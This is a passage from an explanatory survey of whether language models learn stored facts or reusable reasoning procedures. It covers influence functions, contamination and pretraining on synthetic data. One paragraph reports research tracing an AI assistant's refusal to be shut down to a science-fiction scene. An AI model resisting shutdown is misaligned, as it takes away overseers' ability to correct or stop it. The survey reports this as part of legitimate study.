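# Knowledge versus reusable reasoning patterns in what language models learn from data

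## Facts, procedures and habits of thought

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numerical settings, called parameters, until its estimates fit a very large body of writing. Such models can state the height of Mount Everest and solve equations that nobody has written down before. Recalling the height seems to need only a memory of some text that contained it, whereas solving a new equation seems to need a method learned from other cases in the text. Researchers disagree about how much of a model's performance comes from memory and how much from method, and about how to find out.

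### How a model learns

Training begins with pretraining. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens before it. The training algorithm then shifts the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. A model D gives a document made of the tokens t₁ to tₘ the log-probability

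log D(t₁ … tₘ) = Σ log D(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

so predicting one token at a time and fitting whole documents are, statistically, the same objective, as Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

Developers then train the model further. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

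Training a model to predict text does not determine whether it learns a fact or a rule. For the sentence "The line through (1, 2) and (3, 8) has slope 3," storing the sentence in the model's parameters improves its prediction of the final "3" just as much as learning to divide the difference in height by the difference in width. Only testing the model on a line that the training text never mentioned would show which it learned. Reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity when the score depends only on the final answer, because a recalled answer and a derived one earn the same score.

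Pretraining puts some pressure on the model to learn rules, because the text is too large to store word for word. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated in an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that one version of the model Llama 3 has room for about 0.07 bits per token of its training text. A rule that covers a million sentences takes up less room than the sentences do. But the pressure is uneven. Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, replied that a model can reproduce a string of random characters, which follows no rule, after one or two training passes over it.

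### Four things a model might take from text

A fact is a specific piece of information that a model has to learn from text stating it. For example, Everest is about 8,849 metres high, and a reader who has never seen that number cannot work it out from general principles.

A procedure is a method that applies to many inputs, such as the rule for finding the slope of a line. A reasoning habit is a more general way of working through many kinds of problems, such as checking a result by substituting it into the original equation, or going back after an error. An epistemic disposition is a tendency in how beliefs are held and revised. The most demanding example is doubting a consensus when the evidence warrants it. All three are reasoning patterns, meaning that a model could reuse them on content it has never seen. Some authors prefer the term "cognitive structure".

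An episode from crystallography shows how much a disposition differs from a fact. On 8 April 1982, Dan Shechtman looked at a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese through an electron microscope and saw rings of ten bright dots. Textbooks defined a crystal as a pattern of atoms that repeats at regular intervals, and no such pattern can have fivefold or tenfold symmetry. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Crystals of golden proportions* (2011), Shechtman checked for a twin crystal, two crystals grown into each other, which can produce odd patterns of dots, and found no sign of one. Colleagues ridiculed him, his superior asked him to leave the research group, and a journal immediately rejected his first article. He published with three co-authors in November 1984.

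Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, rejected the finding. He proposed instead that the material consisted of twinned crystals with a very large repeating unit, which had 1,168 atoms in his first version. *Quasicrystals*, a first-hand account by one of Shechtman's co-authors, explains that each twin would have added rows of evenly spaced spots to the data, and there were no such rows. The large repeating unit was harder to dismiss, because the co-authors had tried and failed to fit units up to 2.5 nanometres across, and Pauling's measured 2.67. But his model also needed boundaries between the twins, and *The Equivalence Between Unit-Cell Twinning and Tiling in Icosahedral Quasicrystals* notes that nobody ever detected any. In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography removed repetition from its definition of a crystal, and in 2011 Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

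A model can learn that whole story as a set of facts, including the jibe that there were "only quasi-scientists", which Shechtman attributed to Pauling and the newspaper *Dawn* repeated. Judging a similar dispute takes more than recalling those facts. If a laboratory reports a measurement that the textbooks rule out, and a famous authority offers a conventional explanation, a good judgement depends on what that explanation predicts, whether anyone has looked for it, and how often such reports turn out to be mistakes. The co-author who wrote *Quasicrystals* first took the pattern for a fivefold twin, which is common in cubic crystals, and changed his mind because of the data. A model that had learned only that lone dissenters win would side with Shechtman, but it would also side with every crank.

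### Why the line is a continuum

Most questions require some recall and some reasoning, so *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knowledge retrieval from reasoning by how much intermediate transformation an answer requires. Retrieval means recalling relevant information with little or no change. Reasoning means deriving the answer through operations such as inference, calculation, comparison or tracking a changing state. Giving the height of Everest is mostly retrieval. Finding the difference in height between Everest and Mont Blanc requires recalling two numbers and subtracting one from the other. Calculating a slope requires recalling a formula and doing several steps of arithmetic.

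Wang and colleagues label 24 sets of test questions as mainly "knowledge-centric" or "reasoning-centric" on this basis, before comparing the activity they produce inside models. The labels come from the design of the questions, which may not match how a particular model answers them. One model can retrieve a stored answer to a slope problem that another has to calculate, so the same question can fall at different points on the continuum for different models.

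Kalai and Vempala instead divide the content into arbitrary and systematic facts. No rule determines an arbitrary fact. Their example is the claim that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. If the training text does not report the lunch, a model cannot infer from the rest of the text whether it happened. A systematic fact, such as 572 < 120523, follows from rules, and a model that has learned the rules can get it right without having seen it.

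The distinction has a mathematical consequence. Kalai and Vempala study a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the frequencies of claims in real text, and ask how often it must hallucinate, that is, generate plausible falsehoods. Leaving out terms that are usually small, their bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration.

The share of facts seen exactly once in a sample is a standard estimate of how much remains unseen. If half of the reports about lunches in a large sample occur only once, about half of the next batch will be new. A calibrated model therefore has to assign roughly half of its probability to lunches absent from the sample. Nearly all of that probability goes to false reports, because they far outnumber the true ones and the model cannot distinguish the two. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025)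 extends the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

No such bound holds for systematic facts, but models may still fail to learn the rules behind them. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, which a model could find by following a simple counting rule. The researchers attribute such errors to a poor model of an existing pattern, and wrong birthdays to the absence of any pattern. Calling a fact systematic therefore means that a model could learn the rule from the data, and we still have to test whether a given model has learned it.

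Some content falls in between. Even an arbitrary fact has systematic consequences. If Wilkins had that sandwich, for example, then she has eaten at Salumeria. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that scientific discoveries fit neither category cleanly, because existing data can make a conjecture more plausible than its rivals without settling whether it is true.

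### Four tests of a reusable pattern

A single correct answer cannot separate a pattern from a stored fact. Four tests do better, though each has a weakness.

A reusable pattern should still work when the content changes. A model that has learned the rule for calculating slopes can apply it to new coordinates, and a model that can weigh a scientific dispute should be able to weigh one involving an invented material and an invented critic. Success on slightly altered problems is weak evidence of a reusable pattern if the training text contained thousands of nearly identical exercises.

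A reusable reasoning pattern should also transfer to another domain. For example, the slope of a line is speed on a graph of distance against time, and the cost of one more unit on a graph of total cost against output. How much transfer to expect depends on the pattern. The slope formula need not help with contract law, but a habit of checking that appears only in algebra is a procedure of algebra rather than a general habit of thought.

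If researchers leave particular facts out of the training text, or weaken them in the finished model, a reusable reasoning pattern should remain. The model may still fail at tasks that need those facts. For example, it can't work out which of two mountains is taller without knowing their heights. Putting the missing facts into the question helps to show whether the model also lacks the pattern. If it can then finish the task, it lacked only the facts.

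Finally, the pattern should appear when it is needed and not otherwise. A model that writes "let me check that" after every line, and never finds a mistake, has learned a phrase. For doubt about a consensus the test has a simple numerical form. Warranted dissent requires

P(reject | consensus wrong) > P(reject | consensus right),

and the gap has to come from the evidence. A model that rejects 80% of consensus views, right or wrong, would do well on a list of cases like Shechtman's, yet its gap is zero. If the gap persists after a researcher removes the evidence from the question, the model is probably recognising the case or reacting to how the question sounds.

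### Contamination

Developers usually compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. These scores are poor evidence about reasoning patterns, mainly because the training data may contain the test questions or their answers, a problem called contamination. For example, a model might score 70% on a benchmark of 1,000 problems. If none of the problems was in its training text, it worked out 700 of them. If 400 were there and the model recalled them all, it worked out only 300 of the remaining 600, or 50%. Outsiders can seldom tell which happened, because developers of the best-known models rarely release the training text.

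Removing exact copies would not end the problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024), a survey of work on the models of that time, describes an experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, who turned problems from a mathematics benchmark into templates that could generate new wordings requiring the same reasoning. Models' results varied from one version to another, which suggests that they had partly memorised. Razeghi and colleagues found that models did better at arithmetic on terms that were frequent in their pretraining data. Familiarity with the terms was enough to raise the score, whether or not the exact question had appeared in the data.

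Mondorf and Plank conclude that researchers should study reasoning behaviour (how a model reaches its answer) as well as reasoning performance (how often the answer is right). Contamination, where test questions appear in the training data, does not prove that a model lacks the reasoning pattern, because the model may have learned both. A low score can underestimate a model's reasoning when the model has the right method but lacks one fact that the question requires.

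### Why the question matters in practice

How developers should fix an error depends on whether it involves a fact or a procedure. More exercises will not teach a model arbitrary facts, such as who had lunch where. A sensible remedy for errors about such facts is a database that the model consults while it answers, and Kalai and Vempala note that their analysis supports this. Developers should address errors in arithmetic or in weighing evidence through better training.

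The distinction also affects the choice of training data, and Karpathy has drawn the most radical conclusion from it. In the interview with Patel he said that in pretraining a model does two unrelated things, picking up knowledge and becoming intelligent by absorbing the "algorithmic patterns" in text. He thinks the knowledge may be holding models back, because they rely on it and do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. He wants researchers to strip much of it out and keep what he calls the cognitive core, an "intelligent entity that is stripped from knowledge but contains the algorithms". Such a model would detect when it needed a fact and look it up. He guesses that a billion parameters could be enough, compared with roughly a trillion in leading models. In his view, present models use most of their capacity to compress low-quality web text, so he would use existing models to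 narrow the training data to its "cognitive components".

Karpathy cited no experiment to support the figure. He would also keep some basic knowledge in the model, because a model that had to look everything up could not think without interruption. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, doubts that reasoning can be separated very far from knowledge. He argues that people learn a technique from concrete examples and generalise it only after much practice, and that removing the examples may remove the technique too. He adds that larger models appear to form more abstract concepts than small ones, and that good reasoning may need these concepts. If he is right, a model trained on text without the particulars would know less and also reason worse.

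## Tracing answers back to training documents

The training documents behind a model's answer to a slope problem should show whether it recalled the answer or worked it out. It suggests recall if the documents state the answer, and a procedure if they explain how to calculate a slope. A text search can show that a document was in the training data, but not whether it affected the answer. Influence functions estimate that effect by predicting how the model's output would change if one training document had slightly more or less weight.

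### How influence functions work

The ideal experiment would remove one document, retrain the model from scratch, and compare the probability of the answer before and after. But this takes a full training run for every document, and the pretraining data contain too many documents for that.

Influence functions slightly change a document's weight in the training loss instead of removing the document. The model's parameters are θ, and L(x, θ) is the loss on document x, which is the negative of its log-probability. If training has found the θ with the lowest average loss, giving document x a little extra weight ε shifts the best θ slightly. For small ε, a first-order approximation of this shift is ε times the rate at which the best θ changes at ε = 0.

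Two quantities determine the rate. The gradient ∇L(x, θ) lists how fast the loss on x rises as each parameter increases, so extra weight on x pushes the parameters the opposite way. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives of the average loss, and it measures how strongly the rest of the data resists a move in each direction. The parameters settle where the push and the resistance balance, which gives

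dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

If f(θ) is the log-probability of the model's answer, the influence of document x on that answer is then

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

A document has a large positive influence if the parameter changes that make the document more probable also make the answer more probable. A negative score means the document makes the answer less probable.

A model with one parameter shows how good the approximation is. Suppose the parameter is the value the model predicts for every number, the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss is half the squared error. The best value is the mean, 3. The gradient for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and the Hessian is 1. Removing the 6 means lowering its weight by a quarter, so the formula predicts that the parameter will fall by 0.75, to 2.25. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2. The estimated change has the right direction and roughly the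 right size, and it would be closer with thousands of numbers, because each would affect the mean less.

Influence functions are hard to apply to language models because the Hessian is too large to store, let alone invert. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it has 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

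EK-FAC ignores interactions between the model's layers, so the Hessian splits into one block per layer. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is the product of the activity entering that weight and an error signal at its output. If the activity and error signal are statistically independent, the block factors into two much smaller matrices, one for each, and inverting these is enough to invert the block. In a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full block has 256 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 32 million between them. The eigenvalue correction keeps the directions from the small matrices but remeasures how sharply the loss curves along each one, using another pass over the data.

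The early results suggested that larger models draw on more abstract connections. Grosse and colleagues examined a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the dialogue. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. But they also found that a text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in reverse order, which would be unexpected if the model had learned the underlying relation.

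### Slopes and mountains

A year later, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) became the founding study of facts and procedures. It traced answers from two Cohere models, versions of Command R with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, back to the pretraining data they shared. Scoring all of that data for a single question would take about as much compute as pretraining, so the researchers sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, spread evenly over the course of training.

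Each model answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The 7B model's reasoning questions were 20 two-step sums, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and 20 slope problems. The 35B model had the same slope problems and 20 linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91. Ruis and colleagues chose reasoning tasks on which the model scored at least 80%, and factual questions half of which it answered correctly. They computed influence on the whole written answer, including the reasoning trace, and divided it by the answer's information content to make long and short answers comparable.

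One problem asks for the slope of the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47). The 7B model wrote out the differences, 74 − 93 = −19 and 47 − 28 = 19, and divided 19 by −19. It then wrote an unnecessary multiplication by −1, which should have made the result 1, but it still gave the correct answer, −1.

To retrieve this solution piece by piece, the model would need text stating that 74 − 93 is −19, that 47 − 28 is 19, and that 19 divided by −19 is −1, whereas following a procedure would require text showing that the slope is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), with any numbers or none. The highly influential documents for slope problems included a JavaScript function that computes this formula and a multiple-choice exercise in which the formula is the correct option, neither of which mentions a particular point.

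Ruis and colleagues searched the top documents for answers by keyword and with a larger model, Command R+, and checked the hits by hand.

| Found among the most influential documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the top 500, factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Answer in the top 500, reasoning questions | 7.4% | 0% |
| How to compute a slope, in the top 100, slope problems | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

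The question about the world's tallest mountain is typical of the factual set. Documents giving the answer ranked 1st, 4th, 6th and 7th in influence on the 7B model, and the top one was a trivia list that included the question. That list was among the ten most influential documents for 4 of the 40 factual questions. A worksheet on the order of operations contains the step 5 − 3 = 2, which one of the arithmetic questions needs, but it was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

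The researchers tested this sharing of documents by correlating all 5 million scores for every pair of questions. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relation. Pairs of factual questions averaged 0.06 for the 7B model and 0.03 for the 35B model. Pairs of slope problems averaged 0.32 for the 7B model, and some pairs reached 0.96 for the 35B model. A document that helps with one slope problem therefore tends to help with others that have different numbers, as one would expect if it contributes to a procedure.

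The models also relied less on each individual document when reasoning than when recalling facts. Per unit of information in the answer, the top documents usually had less total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones, and this influence varied less across reasoning questions. It is partly luck whether a sample contains the few pages that matter for a particular fact, whereas many different documents can help a model calculate a slope.

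The influential documents also came from different sources for factual and reasoning questions. For factual questions, Wikipedia was five to six times as common among the top 50 documents as in the training data. For reasoning questions, StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites that often discuss programming, was 50 times as common as in the training data for the 7B model and 62 times for the 35B model. Other sources of code were about twice as common as in the training data. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models apply procedures learned from documents containing similar reasoning, and that developers may not need to cover every case in the training data.

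### Procedure or layout?

Slope problems share words as well as a method, and the models tend to lay out the answers in the same way. Ruis and colleagues therefore added ten control questions per model that looked like reasoning questions but needed no reasoning. One states that a line has a slope of −22 and then asks for its slope. For the 7B model, document scores for this question had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those for the real slope problems, so the topic alone cannot explain the result.

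The controls do less to rule out the effect of layout. The scores cover the model's whole written answer, and answers to the control questions lack the rows of calculation found in answers to the real ones. Layout clearly has some effect. Two slope answers from the 35B model that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Two from the 7B model that used the same formula and reached the same slope, −22, had a correlation of only 0.55, apparently because one had fewer line breaks. A better control would keep the layout and change the procedure, for example by asking for the midpoint between two points in the same sequence of steps.

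After allowing for such similarities, the evidence for procedures is good for slopes, moderate for arithmetic and poor for linear equations. For the 35B model, 138 of the 190 pairs of slope problems had a higher correlation than any slope problem had with a question of another kind. For the 7B model, the count was 120 of 190 for slopes and 84 of 190 for arithmetic. For linear equations it was only 34 of 190, and Ruis and colleagues attribute those correlations mainly to superficial features.

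The finding about code is weaker than the multipliers suggest, because code and StackExchange were also over-represented for the control questions and among the documents that made correct reasoning less probable. Code affects these models' mathematical writing in some way, but the rankings do not show that the models learn to reason from it.

Scores for questions from different reasoning tasks had almost no correlation. Slope problems and two-step arithmetic both involve subtraction, so if the models had learned one general procedure for subtracting, one might expect some documents to help with both. The evidence supports the view that models learn procedures that carry over to new numbers within a task, but it does not show that they learn reasoning habits that carry over between tasks.

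### What the sample leaves out

The 5 million documents are a small part of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may instead retrieve the steps of their calculations from rare pages that the sample missed. The influential documents in the sample would then be unimportant overall, even though they ranked above the rest of the sample.

The researchers give several reasons to doubt this. The top documents are plainly relevant, the correlations within tasks are strong, and the control questions do not reproduce them. It also seems unlikely that a model would depend on rare pages to subtract small numbers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents that contained the answer to a step but ranked outside the top 500, so the sample did include answers that had little influence.

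For slopes and linear equations, however, they found only three such step answers in the sample, so the absence of answers from the top 500 is weak evidence about those tasks. The gap between reasoning and facts also narrows if one counts answers to single steps, since a full answer to a reasoning question needs every step. For the 7B model, 9 of 43 documents that contained the answer to a step ranked in the top 0.02%, compared with 35 of 73 documents that contained the answer to a factual question. Step answers were less influential than facts, but their influence was not negligible. Documents explaining the slope formula rank near the top across many problems, which is more persuasive evidence than the missing answers.

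For the 35B model, the top documents held a larger share of the total positive influence for reasoning than for facts. Ruis and colleagues had expected a model that generalises to draw on many documents, each contributing a little. The result is compatible with individual documents having less influence on reasoning, because a small total can still be concentrated in a few documents. The researchers suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence for facts over many documents. They also suspect noise. For the slope problem with the most concentrated influence, the top document was a page about a lunar eclipse seen from Kiribati in 1946.

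The influence calculation also leaves out part of the model. Language models alternate between feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and attention layers, which move information between tokens. EK-FAC is not properly defined for attention, so Ruis and colleagues treated the attention mechanism as fixed and measured influence only through the feed-forward layers. To answer a slope question, the model has to carry numbers such as 93 and 28 from the question into the formula, and attention may well do this. The correlations hardly depended on the numbers in the questions, and the researchers suggest that the attention layers may determine the numbers. If so, the method captures influence on the answer's template better than influence on its arithmetic.

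It is unknown how much this omission distorts the scores of large models. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) compares both versions on a tiny model with about 1.6 million parameters in these layers. Leaving out attention lowered the accuracy score of the estimates from 0.612 to 0.523. That loss is tolerable for ordinary text, but the test did not involve reasoning.

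### Can the scores be trusted?

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Developers usually stop before that point, and the standard corrections to the formula change what it estimates. Grosse and colleagues accept that the result poorly predicts the effect of retraining without a document. They interpret it instead as an estimate of how the finished model would change if a document's weight changed slightly and the model stayed close to its current state. They expect the method to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits inside the network.

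This is a serious limitation for the study of reasoning. Suppose a few million exercises set off a reorganisation early in training that taught a model to subtract. Those exercises might have little influence on the finished model, which no longer needs them. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that data which helped to form an ability may later become redundant. The rankings may therefore show which documents keep a procedure in place rather than which ones first taught it.

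Ruis and colleagues checked their method by retraining on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or subtraction, then removed 2,000 examples and trained again. Accuracy was 57% when they removed examples at random and 38% when they removed the most influential ones. Removing the examples ranked highest by a simpler method, which compares gradients and ignores the Hessian, gave 43%. On RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, they removed 2,500 of 10,000 examples, and accuracy was 81% after random removals and 74% after removals of influential examples. The scores therefore identify data that matter for accuracy, but nobody has repeated the check on the pretraining of a 7B model, which would be extremely expensive.

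Other evaluations are less favourable. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports poor performance in most of the settings it covers. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for methods that trace outputs to data, and found that no method was best on every task. In some applications, simple alternatives that do no tracing matched or beat these methods. The benchmark tests EK-FAC on finding toxic examples and the sources of facts, but neither task shows whether EK-FAC can find the sources of a procedure.

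*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test. The researchers trained two small models, removing every sentence with a chosen property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("the boy hurt himself"), from the training data of one. If only the model that had seen those sentences preferred "himself" to "herself", the preference must have come from them, and a good tracing method should rank them highly. Across four grammatical phenomena and a set of facts, the top-ranked examples were relevant on average but often lacked the property itself. The researchers used a close relative of EK-FAC that omits the eigenvalue correction; in their experience, the correction brought no clear benefit.

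Removing documents to check influence scores works only when the property being tested comes from particular sentences. A procedure for calculating slopes may come from thousands of texts about subtraction, fractions and graphs, leaving no particular set of documents to remove. Influence scores are therefore hardest to verify when a model has learned something general.

A high score also doesn't show why a document matters. Matlin and colleagues describe how Coalson and colleagues tried to make a small model less toxic by deleting influential documents. Removing the top 10% reduced toxicity by no more than a tenth. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues could reduce toxicity four- to tenfold only after separating these influences. A worked slope problem could likewise score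 highly because of its formula, its layout or its vocabulary.

The original data give another reason for caution, because a document ranking for one model evidently cannot stand in for a ranking for another. The two Command R models had the same pretraining data and shared 36 questions, yet the correlation between their document scores averaged 0.02. Even when both gave an identical answer about the capital of Belgium, it was only 0.19. Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models depend on different and more abstract data. It could also mean that the scores depend heavily on incidental features of each model, though they are not pure noise, since correlations within one model can exceed 0.9.

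### Models with open training data

Outsiders cannot repeat the Command R experiment because Cohere's pretraining data are private. The OLMo 2 models have a fully public training corpus, which allows a more direct approach than estimating influence. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) built test questions from documents in the corpus and used exact text matching to count how often the people and things in those questions appeared in it. They compared these questions with others about events after the models' release.

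Accuracy on factual questions depended strongly on exposure to the material in training. The 7B model correctly answered 70% to 76% of multiple-choice questions about seen material and 33% to 34% of those about unseen events. The 32B model reached 80% to 83% and about 44%, so a much larger model still could not supply facts that its data lacked. The size of the gap is partly an artefact, because Ye and colleagues had tried to avoid contamination by dropping every unseen question that any of the models could answer in open-ended form, which left only hard ones. Exposure did not guarantee recall. For rare facts, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could identify the right answer 84% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 54% of the time.

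Ye and colleagues also report on a reasoning habit, checking one's own answers. Models judged their answers with 83% accuracy on trained content but only 49%, the level of guessing, on unseen content. Much of this apparent skill may be a fixed tendency to say yes or no, so the drop may not show that the habit fails on new content. The 32B model answered 83% of the seen academic questions correctly, so it would have scored 83% at judging them by approving every answer. It scored 84%. The 7B model's judgments were 28% accurate on those questions and 61% to 66% accurate on unseen ones, roughly what it would have scored by rejecting nearly every answer.

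Ye and colleagues tested models on math problems from the training data and on new ones, comparing models after ordinary fine-tuning with models after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They conclude that reinforcement learning builds real reasoning ability in the smaller models, but that in larger ones it mostly reduces the number of attempts needed to reach answers they could already produce. The gains were smaller for writing code. Matching text in the training data is much stronger evidence of exposure than an influence score, but it cannot identify which training documents a correct solution depends on.

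No one appears to have directly repeated the Command R study outside mathematics, and the nearest work uses other methods. Matlin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xinyi Wang and others that traced knowledge tasks to something like memorised text and reasoning tasks to something more like generalisation. They also cite their own earlier work on social reasoning, which found that social and technical questions drew on different parts of the training data. That work used targeted unlearning, a technique for suppressing what a model learned from chosen data. They warn that unlearning is an imperfect substitute for retraining, because a suppressed ability can return when the model trains on unrelated facts.

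## Pretraining on data that has structure but no facts

A web page about slopes contains a formula along with particular numbers, names and phrases, so tracing a model's answer to that page cannot fully separate procedures from facts. Some researchers instead train a model first on meaningless sequences that a short program generates, such as strings of balanced brackets, and then on ordinary text. The sequences contain no facts about the world, so if this model learns language, code or mathematics better than an identical model that skipped the first stage, such facts cannot explain the improvement.

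Researchers call the first stage procedural pretraining or pre-pretraining. It is short, usually a few per cent of the training tokens or less. If it improves later training on text, the improvement cannot come from facts learned in the first stage, because that data contains none. But the model might still use its better starting point to memorise facts from the text faster. The improvement also does not show that a reasoning pattern carried over, since the first stage could simply leave the parameters at values from which training goes more smoothly.

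For mathematical reasoning, the idea goes back to *LIME* (2021), which used three artificial tasks modelled on deduction (applying a rule to a case), induction (inferring a rule from cases) and abduction (inferring which case would explain a result). Pretraining on these tasks improved results on four mathematical benchmarks and added negligible computation. But *LIME* warns that the three concepts served only as inspiration and that a model need not learn those abilities from the tasks, a warning that also applies to all the later work.

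### Brackets and cellular automata

A Dyck language consists of all correctly nested strings of brackets. One such string is

( [ ] { [ ] } )

After the first two symbols, the only closing bracket allowed is "]", because the square bracket opened last. The final ")" has to match the first symbol, seven places earlier. To predict closing brackets, a model has to keep track of which brackets are open and the order in which they opened. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used strings of 128 symbols with 4, 8 or 16 kinds of bracket.

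A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change at once according to a rule about their neighbours. In the automaton known as Rule 110, each cell is 0 or 1. A cell becomes 0 if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0, or if it and both its neighbours are 1. Otherwise it becomes 1. Treating everything outside the row as 0, a row of five cells develops like this:

00001 → 00011 → 00111 → 01101

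A model that has to predict the next row from the current one can succeed by learning the rule. But the rule never changes, so in a sense the model learns one fact about an artificial world.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on sequences of grids. Each grid has 12 × 12 cells with ten possible states, and a small neural network with random weights determines how one grid changes into the next. The program cuts each grid into 36 patches of four cells and turns each patch into one of 10⁴ = 10,000 possible tokens, and the language model reads one grid after another. Because every sequence uses new random weights, the model cannot memorise the rule. To predict well, it has to work out the rule from the grids it has already seen in that sequence.

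### Gains in language, code and mathematics

Jiang and colleagues began with tiny two-layer models to see which skills each kind of data improves. One test lists 30 pairs of markers and values, repeats one marker, and asks for its value. Models without a warm-up got 11% right, while models first trained on four kinds of bracket got 98%. Rule 110 instead helped with adding ten-digit numbers written backwards, raising accuracy from 76% to 91%, though results varied widely between runs. Some warm-ups did harm, such as training on a simulated stack (a memory in which the last item added is the first removed), which cut accuracy at sorting numbers from 83% to 21%.

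The researchers then trained models with about 124 million parameters on real data, after warm-ups such as sorting symbols or deleting duplicates. With about 2 million warm-up tokens, a model matched the performance of one without a warm-up using 55% of the web text or 67% of the code. For mathematics exercises, a model with 10 million warm-up tokens did so using 86% of the data. At 1.3 billion parameters, a model with 82 million warm-up tokens did so using 66% of the web text or 75% of the code.

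These savings are large, but the training runs were short, and a head start matters most early in training. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on 6.6 billion tokens of web text, about five per parameter, whereas a common rule of thumb for efficient training is 20. Jiang and colleagues also compared the warm-up only with no warm-up, not with a warm-up on the same amount of extra text.

Lee and colleagues made that comparison by giving separate models 164 million tokens of automata, brackets or ordinary text, then training all of them on the same larger collection of web text, mathematics or code. In their main experiments, they used a model with 1.6 billion parameters and measured its perplexity on text it had not seen. A perplexity of 14 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

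| Warm-up data | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| General web text (C4) | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |
| Educational web text (FineWeb-Edu) | 14.66 | 8.16 | 1.89 |
| Brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| Cellular automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |

Training on the automata first reduced perplexity by 4% to 6%, while training on an equal amount of text made almost no difference. The text added less than 2% to the 9 billion tokens of web text that followed, so its small effect is unsurprising. But the automata also helped more than 1.6 billion tokens of educational text, ten times as much data. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the advantage lasted through 98 billion tokens, about 33 per parameter. Short training runs like those of Jiang and colleagues therefore cannot fully explain gains of this kind.

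Better prediction of text is weak evidence of better reasoning, because perplexity also falls when a model learns more names, dates and common phrases. The gains on reasoning tests were much smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the automaton model solved 4.4% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 3.8% for the model without a warm-up. With 32 attempts per problem, they solved 37.9% and 36.6%, respectively, while the bracket model solved 37.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the automaton model's score.

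On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the automaton model scored 36.5% with four attempts, compared with 25.9% for the model without a warm-up. A warm-up on educational text gave most of the same improvement, reaching 33.5%, and with only one attempt the automata gave no advantage.

### Which layers carry the benefit

To find the source of the gain, both groups kept the warmed-up parameters in some layers and reset the rest to random values. In the tiny models, the useful part was mostly in the attention layers. A warm-up on copying sequences raised accuracy at finding a marker's value to only 19% when Jiang and colleagues kept all the layers, but to 99% when they kept only the attention layers. The feed-forward layers had apparently learned something about copying that interfered with the new task.

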